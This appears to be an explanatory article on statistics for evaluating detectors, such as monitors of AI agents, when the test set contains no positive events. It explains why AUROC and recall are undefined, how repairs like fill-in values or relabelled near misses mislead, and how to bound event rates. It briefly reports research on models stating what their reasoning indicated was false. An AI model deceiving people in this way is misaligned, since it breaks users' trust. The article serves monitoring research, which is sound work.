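# Evaluating a detector when the test set contains no positive events: why AUROC is undefined and what to report

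## What an evaluation of a detector counts

A detector is a procedure that reads a record of some activity and raises an alarm when it finds signs of a particular event. Smoke alarms, fraud filters and hospital early-warning scores are detectors, and so are the monitors that AI developers run over the work of AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by issuing commands, editing files and calling other software. Evaluators collect records, check whether the event happened in each, run the detector over them and count how often it was right. The usual measures of quality are calculated from these counts, and several of them need records in which the event happened. Test sets for serious misbehaviour by AI agents often contain no such records.

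### Units, events and alarms

The *unit* is what the evaluator labels and counts once, such as one run of an agent from instruction to finish, one conversation, or one hour of operation. The *event* is what the detector is meant to catch. A unit that contains the event is a *positive*, as in a medical test, and any other unit is a *negative*. The choice of unit changes the counts and the figures computed from them. If an agent misbehaves at one step of a 400-step run, the evaluator counts one positive in one unit when the unit is the run, and one positive in 400 units when the unit is the step.

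A detector gives each unit a numerical *score*, which is higher when the unit looks more suspicious, and raises an *alarm* when the score is above a *threshold*. The evaluator has to fix the threshold before looking at the test labels, because seeing them can bias the choice towards the value that makes the detector look best. Roberts, Hazan and colleagues (2023) also call for this in *The curious case of the test set AUROC*, because a model needs a threshold already in place when it is used on new data.

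Five invented runs are enough to show the arithmetic. The threshold is 0.6.

| Run | Contains the event? | Score | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.9 | yes |
| B | no | 0.7 | yes |
| C | yes | 0.5 | no |
| D | no | 0.5 | no |
| E | no | 0.2 | no |

Each run falls into one of the four cells of the *confusion table*. Run A is a true positive (event, alarm), and run C is a false negative, or miss (event, no alarm). Run B is a false positive, or false alarm (no event, alarm), and runs D and E are true negatives (no event, no alarm). The basic rates are ratios of the counts in these cells, and they differ mainly in their denominators.

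| Measure | Numerator | Denominator | In the five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | positives that raise an alarm | all positives | 1/2 |
| False-alarm rate | negatives that raise an alarm | all negatives | 1/3 |
| Precision | positives that raise an alarm | all alarms | 1/2 |
| Missed-event rate | units that contain the event and raise no alarm | all units, positive and negative | 1/5 |

In medicine, recall is called sensitivity and precision is called positive predictive value. The false-alarm rate is also called the false positive rate, and it equals one minus specificity. The missed-event rate is the share of all units that are missed events. It differs from the textbook miss rate, or false negative rate, which divides the same misses by the positives alone and so equals one minus recall (1/2 in the five runs).

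*Lead time* is the time from a detector's first alarm to the start of the event. It applies to detectors that update their score as a unit unfolds. If the score of run A first passes 0.6 at minute 12 and the event begins at minute 20, the lead time is eight minutes. An alarm at minute 23 would give a lead time of minus three minutes. The detector raises no alarm on run C, so that run has no lead time. The average lead time includes only the positives on which the detector raised an alarm. A detector that catches only the slow, obvious cases can therefore have a long average lead time, so the average means little without recall.

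Precision differs from recall and the false-alarm rate in its dependence on the *event rate*, the share of units in the population of interest that are positives. Bulgakov and Turchin (2026), in *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction*, write the relation out:

precision = (event rate × recall) / (event rate × recall + (1 − event rate) × false-alarm rate)

If one unit in ten is a positive, about 93% of the alarms from a detector with a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 0.7% are real. If one unit in a thousand is a positive, only about 10% of the same detector's alarms are real. Accuracy, the share of all units on which alarm and label agree, is misleading when positives are rare. Bulgakov and Turchin point out that at an event rate of 1%, a model that always predicts "no event" reaches 99% accuracy but detects none of the events.

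### AUROC, computed two ways

Recall and the false-alarm rate describe a detector at one threshold. Lowering the threshold can raise both but never reduces either, so higher recall may come with more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall on the vertical axis against the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis as the threshold falls. AUROC is the area under this curve. A value of 1 means that some threshold separates positives from negatives perfectly, and random scores give 0.5 on average.

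To draw the curve from data, one marks a point for each threshold and joins neighbouring points with straight lines, a construction that *Assessing binary classifiers using only positive and unlabeled data* (2015) sets out. For the five runs:

- With the threshold at 0.9 or higher there are no alarms, and the curve starts at a false-alarm rate of 0 and a recall of 0.
- Just below 0.9, run A raises an alarm. Recall rises to 1/2.
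- Just below 0.7, run B joins it. The false-alarm rate rises to 1/3.
- Just below 0.5, runs C and D raise alarms together, because their scores tie. Recall reaches 1 and the false-alarm rate 2/3, and the line between the two points slopes.
- Just below 0.2, run E raises an alarm as well, and both rates are 1.

The area consists of three vertical strips, each 1/3 wide. Their average heights are 1/2, 3/4 and 1, so the area is 1/3 × (1/2 + 3/4 + 1) = 0.75.

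The same number comes from a count that uses no curve. Pair every positive with every negative and ask which of the two has the higher score. Two positives and three negatives make six pairs. Run A outscores B, D and E, which is worth three points. Run C loses to B, ties with D for half a point and beats E for one. The total is 4.5 points out of 6, again 0.75. In general:

AUROC = (pairs in which the positive scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) / (positives × negatives)

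The two results agree because the plot is a grid with one cell for each pair of a positive and a negative. Each negative takes up 1/3 of the width and each positive 1/2 of the height, which gives six cells. The cells under the curve are the pairs that the detector ranks correctly, and the sloping line cuts the tied pair's cell in half. *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic* (1982), a radiology paper, interprets the area as the probability that a randomly chosen diseased subject ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one. Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, define the area as this probability, with ties counted as half.

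AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving all five scores would leave AUROC at 0.75, but the detector would no longer raise any alarms at a threshold of 0.6. Roberts and colleagues therefore warn that AUROC can stay stable across datasets while the scores drift and the chosen threshold stops working.

Researchers disagree about whether AUROC suits rare events. *What can we Learn from Predictive Modeling?* (2016), written for political scientists, argues that it generally does not and recommends a precision-recall curve. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) responds to such arguments that AUROC has a clear meaning and does not mislead anyone who keeps to it. The medical guidance is more convincing, because AUROC measures how well scores separate two groups, while precision measures what fraction of alarms are real. This dispute concerns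 test sets with few positives. When there are none, neither curve can be drawn, because both plot recall, which is undefined without at least one positive.

### A monitor and 2,000 runs

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a monitor catches agents that use credentials nobody gave them. The unit is one agent run, and the event begins when the agent first uses such a credential. The evaluators take 2,000 held-out runs, which played no part in building the monitor or choosing its threshold. Reviewers read every run in full and label it without seeing its score. If they read only the runs with alarms, they would count any run with a missed event as a true negative.

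The reviewers find the event in none of the 2,000 runs. The monitor raises an alarm on 14.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run contains the event | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Run does not contain the event | 14 | 1,986 | 2,000 |

The lower row still gives a false-alarm rate for this sample of 14/2,000, or 0.7%. The upper row is empty, so every measure that divides by its total is undefined. Recall is 0/0, one of the cases that *The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification* (2023) lists as undefined. There is no lead time because no event started. AUROC is an average over pairs of one positive and one negative, and this sample has 0 × 2,000 = 0 such pairs.

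Three other figures can be calculated from the table, but a careless reader could mistake them for findings about the monitor. Precision is 0/14, but any monitor that raised an alarm on these runs would have a precision of zero, however good it was. The missed-event rate is 0/2,000, and it would be zero for any monitor because these runs contained no events to miss. Accuracy is 1,986/2,000, or 99.3%, but a monitor that never raised an alarm would have scored 100%.

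### How often the upper row is empty

When a test set contains no positives, the sampling was usually sound, even if the developer suspects otherwise. If the event rate is *p* and the units are independent, each unit is negative with probability 1 − *p*, and all *n* are negative with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an event rate of 1 in 1,000 and 2,000 runs, the evaluators would expect two positives on average, but the probability of getting none is 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 13.5%.

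| True event rate | Expected positives in 2,000 units | Chance of no positive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 20 | about 2 in a billion |
| 1 in 500 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 13.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2 | 81.9% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.02 | 98.0% |

Agent runs are unlikely to be fully independent, because evaluators often run the same task several times, and an event that occurs in one run of a task may occur in all of them. Suppose that the 2,000 runs are 200 tasks with ten repeats each, and that each task has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing the event in all ten repeats and otherwise never produces it. The event rate is still 1 in 1,000 and the expected number of positives is still two, but the chance of having no positives rises from 13.5% to 0.999²⁰⁰, about 82%.

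Measured rates of misbehaviour span much of the range in this table. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) used automated graders to label ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. Per 100,000 assistant turns, the graders flagged 322.3 in which the model presented something as true that its own reasoning indicated was false, and 4.6 in which it praised or helped extremist causes. The graders may have made errors, but if these rates are correct, a sample of 2,000 independently drawn turns would have about a 0.2% chance of containing no fabricated facts and about a 91% chance of containing no extremist content.

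A test set may also contain no positive events even when its prompts are chosen from the places where such events are most likely. OpenAI keeps a set of test prompts taken from conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. On those prompts, the unsafe rate for extremism was 0.0% for GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues report that all four models produced such content in real use, at rates between 0.1 and 4.6 per 100,000 turns.

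Safety evaluators encounter test sets with no positives more often than most people who test detectors. Bulgakov and Turchin, writing mainly about medicine, call an event rare when 1% to 15% of cases are positive. Cardiac arrest strikes roughly 1% to 4% of adults admitted to hospital, so 2,000 admissions would include at least 20 positives on average. In AI systems, severe failures tend to be rare, partly because developers train against severe misbehaviour that shows up often and hold back models that still display it. The severe failures that reach users are therefore mostly those too rare to have shown up before release. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, which a simulated deployment of 1 million conversations would probably not contain. If the conversations are independent, the chance of missing it is about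 90%. A service that later handled 100 million conversations would encounter it about ten times.

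## Finding out why AUROC has no value, and which repairs fail

### The formula with no positives

With *m* positives and *n* negatives, AUROC is the total points from the pair count divided by *m* × *n*. The credential monitor's test set has *m* = 0 and *n* = 2,000, so the total and the divisor are both 0. The fraction 0/0 has no value because any number multiplied by 0 gives 0, so an AUROC of 0.2 would fit as well as 0.9.

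AUROC also does not approach any particular value as the number of positives falls to zero. With one positive, it is the share of the 2,000 negatives that score below that positive, counting ties as half, and this share can be anywhere from 0 to 1.

The monitor may still have a true AUROC, because the population AUROC is defined whenever the event rate *p* is strictly between 0 and 1. If agents misuse credentials in one run in 10,000, the evaluators have not yet seen how well the monitor ranks those runs. Steinke and Zakynthinou bound the gap between a trained detector's AUROC on its training sample and its true AUROC. Their bound has p(1 − p)n in the denominator, where *n* is now the size of the whole sample. For a rare event, this product is close to the expected number of positives, so the bound guarantees very little when even a large sample has hardly any positives.

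Other measures fail in different ways on the same 2,000 runs, some without any visible sign. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Forman and Scholz (2010), in *Apples-to-Apples in Cross-Validation Studies*, point out that many papers and software libraries rewrite it as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. The harmonic mean is undefined here because recall is undefined, but the rewritten formula gives 0. Average precision is the mean of the precision values measured at each positive in the ranking, starting from the highest score. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a positive, 0 for a negative), and lower is better.

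| Measure | The monitor, 2,000 negatives | A monitor that gives every run a score of 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0/0, undefined | 0/0, undefined |
| F1 as a harmonic mean | undefined | undefined |
| F1 from counts | 0/14 = 0 | 0/0, undefined |
| Average precision | no positives to average over, undefined | undefined |
| Precision | 0/14 = 0 | 0/0, undefined |
| Accuracy | 99.3% | 100% |
| Brier score | 0.006 | 0 |

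The Brier score in the table assumes that the monitor's scores are probabilities, 0.7 for each of the 14 runs with an alarm and 0.05 for each of the rest. Like accuracy, the Brier score looks good here and is best for a monitor that never raises an alarm. Nikolopoulos (2025), in *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts*, notes that accuracy converges to the true negative rate as the event rate falls towards zero. On a test set without positives, the two are equal. An evaluator who used such data to choose the most accurate threshold would therefore set it above the highest score, and the monitor would never raise an alarm.

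### What software returns in place of AUROC

The Python library scikit-learn used to stop with an error when the labels contained only one class. Its AUROC function now returns NaN ("not a number", a marker for a missing value) with a warning, according to the release notes in scikit-learn's *Version 1.6* (2024). The function's own documentation, scikit-learn's *roc_auc_score*, does not mention this case. The R package yardstick also returns a missing value with a warning, and its developers' tests, in yardstick's *tests/testthat/test-prob-roc_auc.R*, check for this.

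Other libraries can return an ordinary-looking number. In TorchMetrics 0.9.3, *AUROC* returns 0 with a warning when a class is missing, and the documentation calls the score "meaningless" in that case. Release 0.10.1 kept that rule. TorchEval, an evaluation library for PyTorch, returns 0.5. PyCaret, which automates the comparison of models, enters 0 when the AUROC calculation fails and logs a warning. scikit-fingerprints' *auroc_score* returns a missing value by default, but the user can choose any number instead, such as the 0.5 and 1.0 given in its documentation. These rules change between releases, and scikit-learn had reached *Version 1.9* (2026) by June 2026. The safest check is to pass three negatives to the installed version and see what it returns.

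The choice matters most when a script averages AUROC over many folds or tasks, because readers can't see the substitute value in the mean. Suppose five of ten equally weighted tasks contain positives. Monitor A has an AUROC of 0.90 on each of those five, and monitor B has 0.80.

| Entry for a task without positives | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
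| 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Missing, and the average skips it | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Missing, and the average keeps it | missing | missing |

Entering 0 for the empty tasks makes two good monitors look worse than random scoring, and entering any constant halves the difference between them. The averages also depend on how many tasks are empty. If eight of the ten had no positives, entering 0.5 would give monitor A an average of 0.58. Two teams could therefore measure the same AUROC for the same monitor on their non-empty tasks and publish very different averages. Skipping empty tasks avoids this, but the result then describes only the tasks in which the event occurred, and readers need to know how many there were.

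### Four causes, in the order to check them

An evaluator can find the cause by counting positives at every stage between the reviewers' label file and the final test set. The easiest faults to repair come first.

A script may have lost the labels when joining them to the detector's scores. Reviewers usually store labels under a run identifier. If one file writes an identifier as 00417 and the other as 417, the rows do not match, and a script that fills gaps with 0 will turn unlabelled runs into negatives. The number of matched labels should equal the number of runs, and an unmatched run's label should stay missing. Packages also differ in which label they treat as positive. With labels 0 and 1, scikit-learn treats 1 as the positive class, while yardstick by default treats the first level as the event, which is 0 if the levels are in numerical order. An evaluator who moved the monitor's data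 between them without converting the labels would have 2,000 "positives", and the false-alarm rate of 0.7% would appear as a recall of 0.7%.

If the join is sound, the definition of the event may exclude every run. For example, no run could be a positive if the event required an agent to log in successfully with a credential nobody gave it, but the test environment contained no service that accepted one. A filter can also remove the positives. A script that discards unfinished runs may discard those that a safeguard stopped when the event began. Evaluators can check for both problems by describing one concrete run that would count as a positive, then confirming that the environment allows it and the filters keep it. If they change the definition, they have to relabel all the runs, again without seeing the scores.

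The next possible cause is how the data was split. If a developer has 10,000 runs with five positives and draws 2,000 at random for testing, the test set has about a 33% chance of containing no positives. The developer can legitimately redraw it by a rule that reserves some positives for testing, provided that nobody has used those positives to build the detector. If the data was split by date, redrawing may not help. Suppose all five events happened in spring and the developer then changed the agent. A test set of the latest runs may well contain no positives. Moving the spring runs into it would produce an AUROC, but one that measures how well the detector catches misbehaviour by an agent no longer in use.

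If the whole dataset has no positives, neither splitting it differently nor adding negatives will make AUROC defined. The positives have to come from somewhere else, and are often constructed. The credential monitor is in this position. All 2,000 labels match their runs, the environment contained credentials that agents could have misused, and the developer's other records contain no credential misuse.

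### Five positives in ten folds

Developers with few positives often use cross-validation. They divide the units into equal parts called folds, train the detector on all folds but one, test it on the remaining fold, and repeat until they have tested on every fold. Suppose a different developer has 10,000 runs, five of them positive, and uses ten folds. The five positives can fall in at most five folds, so at least five folds have no AUROC. If the developer assigns runs to folds at random, the expected number of folds without a positive is 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9.

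Randomly assigning examples to folds can leave a fold with no positives even when the dataset has dozens of them. With ten folds, the chance that at least one has no positives is about 79% with 20 positives and 5% with 50. Forman and Scholz add that researchers repeat such trials over many datasets and classes. With 100 positives, the chance is only about 0.03% in one trial but about 23% over 1,000 independent trials.

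Stratified splitting gives every fold the same number of positives, to within one. The developer with five positives can therefore use at most five folds without leaving one with no positives. If a monitor looks for many kinds of event in the same runs, one split may not balance them all. Stratified splitting also ignores whether positives are related. If three of the five come from repeats of one task, a split that puts them in different folds lets the detector train on near copies of its test cases, which biases AUROC upwards. Keeping each task's runs in one fold removes this bias, but the five positives then form only three groups, so at most three folds can each contain a positive.

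The developer can also pool the scores from all ten folds and compute a single AUROC, which is defined as long as one fold has a positive. But each fold's scores come from a separately trained detector, and the detectors may use different scales. Forman and Scholz trained a text classifier in four stratified folds on a dataset with 38 positives. The AUROCs for the separate folds were 96%, 91%, 94% and 87%, an average of 92%, but the pooled AUROC was 80%.

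Pooling has a further downward bias when there are few positives. For example, suppose a model gives every run the same score, equal to the share of positives in its training data. When the held-out fold contains one of the five positives, four remain among the 9,000 training runs and the score is 4/9,000. When the held-out fold contains no positives, the score is 5/9,000. If the positives lie in five separate folds, each one ties with the negatives in those five folds and scores below every negative in the other five. The pooled AUROC is therefore about 0.25, although the model has no information about any run and should get 0.5.

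None of this applies to a detector that stays the same throughout, such as a language model with one fixed prompt. Its scores are all on the same scale, so the evaluator can compute one AUROC over all 10,000 runs without folds, as long as nobody used the five positives when writing the prompt.

For detectors that need retraining, Forman and Scholz recommend averaging the AUROCs of the separate folds. When some folds contain no positives, the average can include only the folds that do. If chance alone decided which folds received positives, leaving out the others introduces no obvious bias, but it discards their negatives, which in this case are half the data.

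F1, by contrast, should be calculated from counts summed over all the folds. Suppose the detector catches all five positives, raises no false alarms in the folds that contain them, and raises one false alarm in each of the five empty folds. Skipping the empty folds gives a perfect F1 of 1, because it discards every false alarm. Entering 0 for them gives 0.5. Summing the counts over all ten folds gives 10/15, or 0.67. Forman and Scholz tested these methods in a simulation of ten-fold cross-validation in which they knew the true F1. When positives were scarce, entering 0 made the estimate too low and skipping undefined folds made it too high, while summing the counts left almost no bias. In one of their real examples, precision was undefined in one of four folds because the detector raised no alarm there. Entering 0 gave 67%, skipping the fold gave 89%, and summing the counts gave 77%.

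Readers often cannot tell which method produced a published figure. Forman and Scholz informally surveyed dozens of articles and found that most omitted this information. The method could vary even within one program. Version 3.6.1 of WEKA, a machine-learning toolkit, pooled the scores in one of its interfaces and averaged over folds in another.

### Repairs that supply the answer themselves

Filling in 0.5 for the missing AUROC implies that the credential monitor cannot tell misuse from ordinary work, because 0.5 is the value for random scoring. A flawless monitor would be given the same figure on this test set. An evaluator who wants to express ignorance can instead say that AUROC might be anything from 0 to 1.

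Adding a pseudo-positive, an invented data point with an invented score, also fails because the evaluator's choice of score determines the AUROC, which is just the share of real runs that score lower. A score just above the threshold ranks above all 1,986 runs without an alarm and gives an AUROC of at least 0.993, while a score at the median gives 0.5. Small corrections to the counts have the same problem. Adding half a caught event and half a missed event to the table makes recall ½ divided by 1, or 50%, for every monitor tested on these runs. With a constructed positive, by contrast, the detector has to read and score an actual record.

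Relabelling near misses is harder to spot, because the records are real and the reviewers may be acting in good faith. Suppose they reread the 14 runs with alarms, find five in which the agent opened a file of credentials without using any, and relabel those five as positives because they seem close enough. Recall is now 5/5. Each new positive also outscores all 1,986 runs without an alarm, so AUROC is at least 1,986/1,995, or 0.995. Both results are high because the reviewers reread only the runs with alarms. Agents may have opened the same file in dozens of the others. Opening the file can be a valid event to study if the evaluators define it in advance and label every run for it without seeing the scores. They then learn the monitor's recall for opening files, which may differ from its recall for misusing credentials.

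Giving credit for near misses can change a result greatly, even under a fixed rule. In *Where the Numbers Come From*, Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026) audited intrusion detectors that look for attacks in a graph of a computer's processes, files and network connections. On one dataset, a detector called ThreaTrace raised 994 alarms, of which seven fell on items labelled as part of an attack, a precision of 0.7%. A more generous rule counts a labelled item as detected if an alarm lies within two links of it, and ignores false alarms that close to an attack. Under that rule, the reported precision for the same 994 alarms was 93.8%. That figure is 12,847 credited items divided by 13,690, so it is not a share of the alarms, and an analyst who relied on it would badly misjudge how many alarms were worth opening.

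Moving positives from the training data into the test set is also unsound unless the developer first rebuilds the monitor without them, as in cross-validation. Suppose the developer used five recorded cases of credential misuse to build the monitor. A monitor that merely stored those five runs and raised an alarm on exact copies would have 100% recall on them and 0% on anything new. Recall would also be distorted, though perhaps less, if the developer used the five cases only to word a prompt or choose a threshold.

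Moon and colleagues measured the effect of a milder kind of contact with the test data. Some of the systems they audited used test labels to choose which saved version of a trained model to report. When they removed this advantage from four configurations of 40 trained models each, performance fell by 0.16 to 0.33 on a 0-to-1 score that combines precision with the share of attacks found. The ranking of the detectors did not change, so checking only which detector ranks first can miss this kind of leakage even when the published scores are much too high.

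### A test cell with only positives

The opposite problem occurs when every unit in a test set, or in one cell of a larger test, is positive. Recall is then defined, but the false-alarm rate is 0/0. AUROC is also undefined, because there are no negatives (n = 0) to pair with the positives. Accuracy equals recall, and precision is 100% for any detector that raises an alarm, so a detector that raises an alarm on every unit scores perfectly on all three.

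*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) reports results for two such cells. Eight language models acted as monitors, looking for errors in 237 written solutions to physics problems. Of these, 130 were sound, 83 reached a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. The last two groups contain only positives, so the paper reports recall for each and takes the false-alarm rate from the sound solutions. Giving the monitors the correct answer raised recall by 0.299 on the solutions with wrong answers. On the 24 with right answers and faulty reasoning, it changed recall by −0.083, with a 95% interval from −0.196 to 0.030, so there was no evidence of improvement.

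A rise in recall within a positives-only cell could come from better detection or from a monitor raising alarms more readily on any input. Another experiment in the same study shows how large the second effect can be. The researchers gave seven of the monitors 50 error-free solutions and told them that a different, incorrect answer was the right one. The share of these solutions on which the monitors reported an error rose by 0.580. Recall alone would not have revealed this, because false alarms occur only on negatives, which recall excludes.

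Adding negatives from elsewhere makes AUROC computable, but what it measures depends on which negatives are added. If an evaluator compares the 83 solutions with wrong answers to the 130 sound ones, a monitor that has access to the correct answer can separate the groups by checking the last line. If the evaluator instead compares the same 130 with the 24 solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, that shortcut no longer works because all 154 final answers are correct. The monitor then has to detect the faulty reasoning.

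## What data without positives can and cannot establish

The 2,000 runs of the credential monitor contain no information about its recall, but they limit how common credential misuse can be. The evaluators can see which quantities the runs give information about by writing down the likelihood, which is the probability of the observed counts for each possible value of the unknowns.

### Why recall drops out

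Call the event rate *p*, the recall *r* and the false-alarm rate *f*. A run drawn at random falls into one of the four cells of the confusion table with these probabilities:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Run contains the event | p × r | p × (1 − r) |
| Run does not contain the event | (1 − p) × f | (1 − p) × (1 − f) |

If the runs are independent, the likelihood is the product of the four probabilities, each raised to the power of the number of runs in its cell. Both cells in the upper row are empty, so their exponents are 0 and they contribute a factor of 1. With *n* negatives, *a* of which raised an alarm, the likelihood is

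(1 − p)ⁿ × fᵃ × (1 − f)ⁿ⁻ᵃ

For the credential monitor, *n* is 2,000 and *a* is 14. The formula does not contain *r*, so two monitors with the same false-alarm rate are equally likely to produce this table, even if one catches every misuse and the other catches none.

Statisticians call a quantity *identified* if enough data of the same kind would determine its value. Negatives identify the false-alarm rate but not recall, because another 20,000 negatives would only increase the exponents in the likelihood, which does not depend on recall. A larger random sample might contain some positives, and the evaluators could then estimate recall using only those positives.

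AUROC is undetermined for the same reason. It could be anything from 0 to 1, even if the evaluators knew exactly how the monitor scores negatives. If they assume that the monitor does no worse than random alarms at any threshold, recall is at least 0.7% and AUROC is at least 0.5, but these limits are too low to be of much use.

In a Bayesian analysis, too, a test set without positives provides no direct information about recall. The analyst multiplies a prior, a probability distribution that expresses beliefs held before seeing the data, by the likelihood to get a posterior. If the prior treats recall as independent of the event rate and the false-alarm rate, the posterior for recall equals the prior. Under this assumption, an evaluator who starts out considering every value of recall equally likely would put 95% probability on the range from 2.5% to 97.5% both before the test and after 2,000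 runs without positives.

The posterior for recall can move if the prior ties recall to the false-alarm rate, but the prior determines the direction. Suppose one evaluator thinks the monitor is equally likely to be sensitive, with a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 2%, or quiet, with a recall of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. Fourteen alarms in 2,000 negatives are about 47,000 times as likely at a false-alarm rate of 0.5% as at 2%, so this evaluator concludes that recall is almost certainly 30%. A colleague thinks the monitor is either well built, with a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, or badly built, with a recall of 30% and a false-alarm rate of 2%. The colleague concludes from the same runs that recall is almost certainly 90%.

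### Training a detector without positives

Developers run into the same gap when they try to train a detector on negatives alone. Logistic regression multiplies each feature of a run by a weight, adds the results to a constant called the intercept, and converts the sum into the probability that the run is positive. Training looks for the weights and intercept that maximize the likelihood of the training labels. When every training run is negative, lowering the intercept always raises the likelihood, because it brings every predicted probability closer to 0.

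| Intercept (all weights 0) | Predicted probability of the event | Likelihood of 2,000 negatives |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.67% | 0.0000015 |
| −10 | 0.0045% | 0.91 |
| −20 | 0.0000002% | 0.999996 |

With only negatives to fit, lowering the intercept moves the likelihood toward 1, but no finite intercept reaches it, so a maximum-likelihood estimate does not exist. This happens whatever weights the developer picks, so the negatives do not determine which features should raise the score. Developers can get a finite estimate by penalizing large coefficients, but the result then depends on the strength of the penalty.

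Two kinds of detector need no positives for training. A one-class detector learns what ordinary units look like and gives high scores to unusual ones. A zero-shot detector, usually a language model, receives a written description of the event and judges each unit against it. Developers can use negatives to set either detector's threshold to a chosen false-alarm rate, but recall stays unknown. A one-class detector may give a low score to an agent that uses somebody else's credential during routine work and a high score to a rare but harmless command. A zero-shot detector may miss misuse that takes a form the description leaves out.

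Good results on other events do not establish that a detector will work on a new one. In *SignalCount*, Agius-D'Arrigo, Ju and colleagues (2026) describe a classifier that scores text records against any criterion a user types in, which their company, OuterSignal, runs before a slower language-model judge. They used the judge's past verdicts on many criteria to convert scores into probabilities that the judge would accept a record. Over all records scoring above a cut-off, predicted and actual acceptance differed by only 0.12 percentage points on average. The estimated number of matching records was still about 15% too high in aggregate, because a conversion that is nearly unbiased over all records can be biased for a single criterion. Similarly, a zero-shot monitor that does well on deleted files might do badly on credentials.

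### An upper bound on the event rate

The likelihood does contain the event rate, in the factor (1 − p)ⁿ. The evaluators can therefore rule out an event rate of 1%, at which 2,000 clean runs would be all but impossible. The usual 95% upper bound is the event rate at which a clean sample would have a chance of exactly 5%. Writing α for the 5% and solving (1 − p)ⁿ = α gives

upper bound = 1 − α^(1/n)

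For 2,000 runs the bound is 0.1497%, or about one run in 670. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln α. When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is close to −ln(α)/n. With α = 0.05 the numerator is 2.996, which rounds to 3. This gives a shortcut called the *rule of three*: after zero events in *n* independent units, the 95% upper bound is about 3/n.

J. A. Hanley and A. Lippman-Hand set out the rule of three for doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, traces the rule in the medical literature back to 1975 and describes its origin as unknown. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons for samples of more than 30. At 30 units the rule gives a bound of 10%,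 compared with an exact bound of 9.5%, and at ten units it gives 30%, compared with 26%.

The 95% confidence level means that if the true event rate were above the bound, a sample of this size would contain no events less than 5% of the time. An evaluator who wants to say that the event rate is *probably* below 0.15% needs a prior, and the choice of prior matters a great deal when no events have been observed. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show that priors which statisticians regard as neutral give different bounds in this situation. For the 2,000 runs, a uniform prior gives a 95% bound of 0.15%, and the Jeffreys prior, which puts more weight near 0 and 1, gives 0.096%.

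Winkler and colleagues also discuss an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand. An old contrast agent for X-rays causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new one has caused none in its first 167. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the new agent's risk, twelve times the known risk of the old one, so the absence of reactions does not show that the new agent is safer. With a prior centred on the old agent's risk, the bound falls to 0.11%. Winkler and colleagues prefer this answer because it uses what doctors already know. Evaluators of AI agents seldom have a well-measured rate of the same misbehaviour from an earlier system, so the bound without a prior is easier for them to defend.

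The missed-event rate, *p* × (1 − *r*), cannot exceed *p*, so the 0.15% upper bound on *p* also applies to it, even though recall is unknown. If the developer made a million more runs of the same kind, the evaluators could say with 95% confidence that the expected number of missed misuses is at most about 1,500. This bound is not evidence that the monitor works, since it would be the same for any monitor, and it holds only while agents misuse credentials this rarely. If a new version of the agent misused them in 5% of runs, up to 5% of runs could contain a missed event.

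Outside evidence about recall would tighten the bound. If other tests showed that recall was at least 80%, the missed-event rate would be at most 0.2 × 0.15%, or 0.03%. Combining bounds this way makes the result more pessimistic than the stated 5% suggests. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out this drawback of the rule of three.

Evaluators often look for many types of event in the same runs. If none of 20 types occurs in 2,000 runs, they can treat "any of the 20" as a single event, and the 0.15% bound applies to every type at once. If only some types occur, the bound for the rest must be wider. For *M* types fixed in advance, Colombi, Beraha and colleagues give ln(M/α)/n as a simple valid choice in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026). This is 0.30% for 20 types. They warn against replacing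 *M* with the number of types that failed to appear, because choosing that number after seeing the data makes the bound too low.

A similar problem arises when evaluators decide during testing when to stop. Suppose they restart the count after every event and publish the first unbroken stretch of 2,000 clean runs. At a true event rate of 0.2%, any given stretch of that length has only a 1.8% chance of being clean, but evaluators who keep going will eventually get one, and the 0.15% upper bound they report will be too low. They can avoid this by fixing the number of runs beforehand or by using a bound designed for repeated checks. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) constructs such a bound for the probability that the next run contains a failure of a kind not seen so far. It stays valid however often the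 developer checks it and whenever testing stops.

### How far a clean result should move a belief

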